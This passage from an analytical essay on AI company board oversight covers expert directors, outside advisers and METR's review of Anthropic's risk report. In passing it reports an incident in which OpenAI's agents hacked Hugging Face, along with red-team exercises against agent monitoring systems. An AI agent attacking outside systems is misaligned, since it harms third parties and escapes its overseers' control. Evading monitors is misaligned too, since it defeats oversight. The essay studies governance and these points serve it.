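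Wang and colleagues found the opposite about dismissals. In S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2007, chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs for poor performance when the board had more industry experts. The two studies covered different companies and partly different years, so the effect of industry knowledge on dismissals remains uncertain.

Wang and colleagues' main test is the closest match to a safety committee's work, because audit committees also check reports that managers have prepared. The researchers asked whether industry experience made committee members better at spotting manipulated accounts or more sympathetic to managers. Committees at the 75th percentile for share of industry experts had about 26% less of an accounting pattern that often indicates manipulation than committees at the 25th percentile. Intentional misreporting was also less likely, by 1.6 percentage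 points from a base rate of 8.4%, although the statistical evidence for this result was weaker.

The reduction in suspicious accounting was clearest at companies that outsiders found hard to assess. Experts on the full board made no significant difference, which suggests that a developer should put its safety expert on the committee that reviews the models.

### Why share price is a poor measure of safety oversight

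Most of these studies measure directors' performance by profits or share prices. A safety committee may have to reduce both by delaying a model, and much of the harm this prevents would have fallen on people who own no shares. *How Scientists on Corporate Boards Drive Innovation by Bridging Research and Development* (Masulis and Yao, 2025) found that companies were better at recruiting and keeping talented inventors from the professional networks of scientists on their boards. Investors would welcome that, but a safety researcher who helped a developer recruit from their network could leave even fewer independent experts for other boards.

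Share prices are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose each of seven developers has a 2% chance of a disaster every year with poor oversight, and half that with good oversight. The chance that none of them has a disaster in five years is 49% with poor oversight (0.98³⁵) and 70% with good oversight (0.99³⁵). So about half the time, investors would have no reason to mark down the badly supervised companies over those five years.

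Misreporting is a better outcome to study because it is more common and reflects directly on the committee's work. The equivalent for a safety committee would be the share of serious flaws in risk reports that its members find before a release.

### What training can do

In three months of part-time study, a capable outsider could learn how developers test models, why a refusal is weak evidence that a model is safe, and what the company's safety policy requires. Reading risk reports from several developers would show which questions any one company tends to leave out. Spending a few days with the staff who try to break a model's safeguards would also help, because a director who has watched a safeguard fail is less likely to accept claims that safeguards work.

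A course is unlikely to teach someone to notice that a result is surprising, or that a report omits an experiment any specialist would have run. People usually learn this by doing the work. Wang and colleagues found that directors' industry experience helped an audit committee more when it was recent and gained as an executive. In the same analysis, the share of members with financial expertise, which could mean no more than an accounting degree, made no significant difference. Earlier studies did find a benefit from financial experts, so general training may still be useful.

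No frontier developer or institute appears to have announced a course for directors who must judge frontier risk reports. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, does teach introductory AI safety to the public, and the National Association of Corporate Directors in the US teaches board members, mostly at companies that use AI, how to oversee it. Either course could be a first step, but a director would then need practice with real evidence.

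A developer could provide that practice, but if its own staff did all the teaching, new directors would learn to see the evidence as the staff do. People from outside the company should teach part of the course and set the final exercise. For example, they could give directors a risk report with ten planted errors before the course and a different one afterwards. If a director found two errors the first time and three the second, the board would know not to rely on that person's technical judgment.

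### A full-time trustee

In an online discussion, a defender of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust described it as a backstop that protects the company's mission, not a group that manages the company day to day. A critic replied that at least one trustee should work for the trust full time, ideally a new trustee who knows the field and would spend much of the time talking to employees and outside experts. The critic also wanted the trust to have its own staff, including a safety researcher Anthropic could not fire.

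Someone could learn much faster under the proposal. Suppose it takes 500 hours to become reasonably good at reading safety evidence. A director who spends 250 hours a year on the role would need two years, even if all of that time went to learning. A full-time trustee working 1,800 hours a year could do it in less than four months. If technical knowledge loses half its value every two years, as the earlier calculation assumed, what the part-time director learned first would have lost half its value by the end of the two years.

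A full-time trustee would depend on the position for a living and might hesitate to risk losing it, especially if it came up for renewal every year. A fixed salary and a single term of several years would reduce that pressure. Trustees do not normally vote on releases, so a full-time trustee would mainly help to choose better directors and notice when they were failing. A full-time director on the safety committee would have more influence over individual models.

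### Disagreement among safety experts

Safety experts disagree with one another, so a board that appoints one may adopt a single school of thought without realising it. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the idea that an AI system with the wrong goals might take control of the world, while two explicitly rejected it. When asked about the field's mistakes, some said it had supported the leading AI companies, and others said it had called for an unhelpful pause in development. Experts from those two groups might well vote differently on whether to delay a model.

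The interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinions, which could exaggerate the disagreement. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and especially pessimistic organisation, was available, which could understate it. AI has also changed a lot since the interviews, and some of the experts have probably changed their minds.

Experts can disagree about a release even if they agree about the evidence. Suppose 95% of safe models pass a test, but so do 40% of models with a hidden dangerous ability. Before the test, one expert puts the chance that a new model has such an ability at 2%, and another puts it at 30%. If the model passes, the first expert's estimate falls to about 0.9% and the second's to about 15%. The first would probably release the model and the second would not, although both read the test result correctly.

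Directors without safety expertise can ask an expert to write down an estimate of the risk and the reasons for it before a test, and then how far the result changed the estimate. They can't easily check how good the test is, but they can ask why the expert started at, for example, 30%, and what an expert who started at 2% would say. The board can then decide how much risk is acceptable, which is not a purely technical question.

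A committee without experts would still hear one school of thought, that of the staff who wrote the risk report, and would have nobody to tell it what other specialists believe. If a board can find only one expert, choosing a sceptic has some theoretical support. *Expertise, Structure, and Reputation of Corporate Boards*, a mathematical study, concludes that the best directors to appoint are biased against the manager, especially when they have a lot of expertise. The study concerns shareholder value, so it supports choosing a sceptic only by analogy.

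### A mixed committee

Outsiders and experts are likely to notice different problems. Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of spotting a technical flaw, such as a test that did not bring out a model's full abilities, while an outsider has a 5% chance, or 20% after training. For a procedural flaw, such as staff changing the pass mark after seeing the results, suppose the expert's chance is 30% and the outsider's is 60%. These figures are guesses, and the calculation assumes that members notice flaws independently.

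| Committee of three | Chance that someone spots a technical flaw | Chance that someone spots a procedural flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Three untrained outsiders | 14% | 94% |
| Three trained outsiders | 49% | 94% |
| One expert and two trained outsiders | 74% | 89% |
| Three experts | 94% | 66% |

Replacing one trained outsider with an expert greatly improves the committee's chance of finding a technical flaw and only slightly reduces its chance of finding a procedural one. Training probably helps less than the table indicates, because people who took the same course are likely to miss the same things. The expert also has to convince the other two members, who could vote down a correct warning they did not understand. A committee could reduce that risk by letting any member postpone a release for two weeks while the company answers written questions.

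The committee also needs its own budget. *Aligning the Stars*, a study of boards' technology committees, found that members' expertise made the committees more effective only when they also had greater financial resources. The study measured new products rather than safety, but a safety expert is also less effective without the money to pay for another test.

If a board can't find an independent expert, it should appoint an outsider with enough time to train in AI safety, and say publicly that nobody on the committee can judge the technical evidence first-hand. Regulators and investors would then know how far the committee depends on the company's staff, and the board would have a reason to keep looking for an expert.

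## Relying on outside advisers

A board that lacks safety expertise can hire outside advisers. They can find problems that a developer's own staff missed or played down, and a board can consult far more experts than it could appoint as directors. But advisers have no vote, and a board with no expert of its own will struggle to tell good advice from bad.

### Hiring advisers and relying on them under Delaware law

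A committee that has to ask the chief executive for money may not get the adviser it wants. US securities rules let the audit committees of listed companies hire their own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. Nasdaq gives pay committees a similar power. Before choosing an adviser, a pay committee must consider six factors, such as how much the adviser's firm earns from the company and whether the adviser owns its shares. All six concern ties to the company and its people, so the committee does not have to consider whether the adviser owns shares in a rival.

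No rule gives safety committees the same power, so a board has to write it into its committee's charter, along with a budget that managers cannot cut.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on advice from carefully chosen experts, provided the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the adviser's expertise. A committee that hired a cybersecurity firm could rely on the firm's opinion about stolen model files, but probably not on its opinion about biological weapons.

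Directors' legal protection for relying on experts has limits, which the Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about Disney directors who had relied on a pay expert. Stockholders can overcome the protection by showing, for example, that the directors did not rely on the expert, chose the expert carelessly, or ignored a problem so obvious that doing so was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the same court refused to protect directors who had approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. The talk did not count as a report they could rely on because he had not seen the merger agreement and knew little about its essential terms. A safety committee should therefore insist on a written report and time to question its author.

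The protection can be weaker for a director who is an expert. In a 2004 case about the buyout of Emerging Communications, a Delaware court held a director with specialist financial knowledge liable for approving an unfair price. The board had an investment bank's opinion that the price was fair, but this director had strong reasons to know it was not. By the same reasoning, a safety expert who relied on a plainly flawed outside report to approve a release could be more exposed to liability than a banker on the same committee. Few experts will have thought about this before they receive an offer, so a recruiter should be ready to explain what insurance the company provides.

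### Standing advisory panels

A standing panel advises on many decisions over several years, so its members can compare one model with the last. Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier examined how to set one up in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023). Their "ethics board" could advise the directors, oversee model releases, support risk assessments or hear from whistleblowers, and is not necessarily a board of directors itself. The paper sets out five choices for the company: the panel's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources.

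The most visible failures have come from disputes over who sits on a panel and from panels' lack of power to bind the company. Google announced an outside AI ethics council in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees protested against one of the members. A panel at Axon, which makes Taser weapons, lasted longer. In 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against a police trial of Taser-equipped drones. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine panel members resigned, and the company paused the project.

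The Axon panel eventually had influence, but only because its members were willing to resign publicly. A company could ignore a less prominent panel with few consequences. A safety committee can make a panel harder to ignore by giving it the right to advise the directors directly and requiring them to answer in writing before a release. A company can also put a panel's funding beyond management's control. Meta paid $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts, so that executives could not stop its funding after an unwelcome ruling.

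Serving on a panel also takes little time, as with the EU's scientific panel, so a developer could expect more experts to accept a few days' work a month than a directorship.

### Evaluation organisations and government institutes

A board that wants a particular model tested needs an organisation with its own staff and software. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, is among the best known. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its list of *Updates* for 2026 includes pre-release evaluations of new models, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and exercises in which researchers tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents.

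Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models from several developers, and they can draw on secret intelligence about how hostile states might misuse a model. Their staff are public employees, so they do not need developers' fees. But a government chooses what its institute investigates, may be unable to share the most useful findings with a company's directors, and can change its priorities after an election. A committee should use these institutes' work but not depend on it.

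These bodies also have ties to one another. The UK institute helps fund METR. METR began inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano also advises CAISI. If OpenAI's safety committee hired METR, Christiano, one of the committee's two safety experts, would be assessing an organisation that grew out of his own.

### METR's work at Anthropic

Two METR publications from 5 November 2026 are the best public example of what an outside adviser can learn inside a frontier developer. One estimates how much faster Anthropic's research has become, and the other reviews what the company wrote about this in its August risk report.

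METR's study of Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also provided scores for unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that this was more access than METR had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

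Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main statistical evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

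METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to more complicated work.

An outside adviser was useful here because the staff's impressions were unreliable. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour still has to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail.

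The review of the risk report is closer to what a safety committee needs. Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

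METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which a director deciding whether to add safeguards would most want to know. A careful director with both versions could have noticed the difference in wording, but it took an expert to calculate the 1.97 figure and know how much weight to give it.

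### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both publications. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. METR could list what it had left out and say where a redaction mattered.

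Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible reason to withhold them, and also a safety reason if faster progress is dangerous. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

Outside investigations can be published with less redaction. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI also had redaction rights, but the investigators said it had cut nothing important to their conclusions. The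 comparison does not prove that OpenAI is more open, because a past incident is easier to describe publicly than the methods a company is using to build its next model.

### How METR is funded

METR relies on donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a large amount of free model access that the companies provide. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, several large foundations, the UK government's institute and staff of Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. It has also received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the safety funders linked to an early Anthropic investor. These ties to Anthropic are indirect, and METR has so many donors that it could probably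 survive losing any one of them.

METR's dependence on developers for access is more serious. It cannot do this kind of work without access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect whether it gets access in future. So far this does not seem to have deterred it from criticising developers. In May 2026 it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months later.

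Individual evaluators can have conflicts too. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with the company, and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review the person's work, which is a sensible minimum for any adviser a board hires.

### Terms a committee should set

The safety committee should choose the adviser and set the question itself, because a manager who expects criticism can pick a gentle critic or ask a narrow question. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had planned to let METR check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but dropped the check midway. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but if the committee had commissioned the check, managers would have needed the committee's permission to drop it.

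Either donors or the company can pay an outside adviser. A donor-funded adviser costs the company nothing but can decline the job or publish on its own schedule. An adviser the company pays by the project has an incentive to please it so as to be hired again. The committee can weaken that incentive by agreeing to a fixed fee for several years and paying it whatever the findings. It should also ask what share of the adviser's income the fee represents. A $1 million contract is half the income of a firm with $2 million in revenue, and even an honest director of that firm would think about the renewal.

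The agreement should name the records, staff and models the adviser may use, and require managers to report every refusal of access to the committee. A single refusal may protect a trade secret, but several about the same training run would justify a meeting.

Directors should receive the adviser's report before managers can edit it. Managers can reasonably ask to correct factual mistakes, but they can do that in a separate note, so that directors see both the original finding and the objection. METR's published work was redacted for the public. Directors already owe the company confidentiality, so trade secrets are no reason to withhold the full text from them. Anyone assessing Anthropic's safety and risk committee should ask whether its members received the unredacted version, and when.

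Publishing an adviser's work helps directors who are not experts, because other specialists can then find mistakes for free. Writing in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent only if evaluators publish their evidence and methods. Publication would also make it harder for companies to hire overly friendly evaluators. If the company must redact the key evidence, the committee could pay a second adviser to read the full version under a duty of confidentiality and report whether the first adviser's conclusions follow.

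Someone has to check whether the company fixes the problems that outside advisers find. When researchers from METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified the fixes. A board committee could ask for a second test to confirm them.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to placing independent evaluators inside the company. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so they could watch a model develop during training instead of seeing it only shortly before release. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

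Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also admitted there were no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

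Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and independence, meaning they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but kept the right to require some redactions. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

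Since December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic have had a joint business that helps other firms adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its income, but a damaging safety report could hurt the joint business's sales. METR has no financial interest in those sales. A committee that receives reports from both should know that Accenture earns money when customers trust Claude.

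Working inside a company can also make an evaluator too sympathetic to it. Bank supervision has had this problem for years, because examiners often spend long periods at one large bank. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. An AI developer could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators every two years and having them report to the safety committee, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

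### Whether there are enough evaluators

METR's website lists 25 technical staff in addition to its leaders. If each of the seven developers in the earlier estimate wanted a team of six, they would need 42 people, which is more than METR's technical staff even if all of them stopped their other research. The nonprofits already share people. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked on the Hugging Face investigation under contract to METR.

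Money will not quickly solve this. Anthropic and Accenture's combined $2 billion comes to $400 million a year. Half of that would pay for 500 evaluators at $400,000 each, close to the 600 people in all of technical safety research in the 2025 count. The companies will have to train newcomers or hire from other safety organisations. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that access is not enough without skilled evaluators and repeatable tests.

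Each team would also need a senior leader whom a board might want as a director. Seven such leaders would be almost a third of the 24 candidates in the middle estimate. An evaluator paid by a developer could not easily become its independent director, and one who had seen the developer's secrets would be an awkward choice for a rival's board.

### Whether advisers end the shortage of directors

The strongest argument for using advisers is that more people are available. The middle estimate implies that about 243 senior safety researchers work outside frontier developers. If half of them would accept a short contract, and a board could tolerate their shares and grants, it would have about 120 potential advisers, five times the number of potential directors.

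A board can tolerate more conflict of interest in an adviser than in a director because an adviser's conflict usually does less damage. An adviser can answer one question and leave, whereas a director takes part in all the board's work. The committee can ask someone with Google shares about cyberattacks and someone else about matching Google's next release. It can also replace a poor adviser within weeks. The Clayton Act's ban on shared directors does not cover advisers.

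Relying on outside advisers works only if somebody on the committee can question their advice. If none of the directors understands the evidence, they will probably do whatever the adviser recommends. The adviser then decides the vote without owing the company a director's duties, and an adviser's conflict of interest matters as much as a director's would.

Hiring a second adviser helps less when both advisers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each has a 20% chance of wrongly calling a dangerous model safe. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they trained in the same place, use the same tests and have the same blind spots, both could be wrong up to 20% of the time. If the second adviser is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong 12% of the time.

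Even the 4% is less reassuring than it looks, because unrelated advisers will disagree about a dangerous model 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The result then depends on what the committee does:

| How the committee decides | Chance of releasing a dangerous model if errors are unrelated | Chance if the advisers always make the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Follows one adviser | 20% | 20% |
| Hears two, and picks one at random if they disagree | 20% | 20% |
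| Hears two, and a director picks the right one in 80% of disagreements | 10.4% | 20% |
| Follows the majority of three | 10.4% | 20% |
| Hears two, and delays if either objects | 4% | 20% |

A second adviser doesn't help a committee that can't tell which of the two is right, but having a director who usually can tell halves the risk. A third adviser would reduce the risk as much, but only if all three make unrelated errors, which is unlikely in such a small field. The committee could instead delay whenever either adviser objects. This requires no expertise, but if each adviser also wrongly objects to 20% of safe models, independently of the other, the committee will delay 36% of them.

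Advisers can make the same errors because they have similar backgrounds or because they rely on the same evidence. METR worked from Anthropic's records, and a second adviser who used the same records would inherit any mistakes in them. It would be better to ask the second adviser to test the model directly.

A director without safety expertise can judge advisers partly by their record. The committee could ask each adviser for forecasts that can be checked later, such as the chance that outside researchers will break a new safeguard within three months. If an adviser gives ten events an 80% chance each and only three happen, the directors can see without technical knowledge that the adviser is overconfident. But a useful record might take years to build, and it would include few, if any, rare disasters.

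### Advisers with opposing ties

A committee that can't find advisers without conflicts could choose two whose interests differ, as courts do when they hear experts from both sides. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. An adviser with ties to the company would approve a dangerous model 40% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. A more sceptical adviser would approve a dangerous model 10% of the time and a safe one 60% of the time. If two advisers with ties to the company both approve the model, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2.1%. If one of each kind approves it, the chance falls to about 0.8%, because the sceptic's approval is harder to get. The drawback is that a safe model would get both approvals only 54% of the time, down from 81%.

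These figures are invented, and the second adviser has to be a real sceptic. A tie to a rival does not guarantee that, since experts with ties to competitors were not reliably harsher on a drug in the studies of FDA committees. A rival's consultant would also see secrets the rival could use, and might share the company's interest in playing down a danger common to all frontier models. A better choice would be a researcher who has publicly criticised the company's safety work and owns no shares in any developer.

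The directors would still have to decide what to do when the sceptic objects. They could ask both advisers to agree in writing on the experiment most likely to change either adviser's mind, then pay for it before voting.
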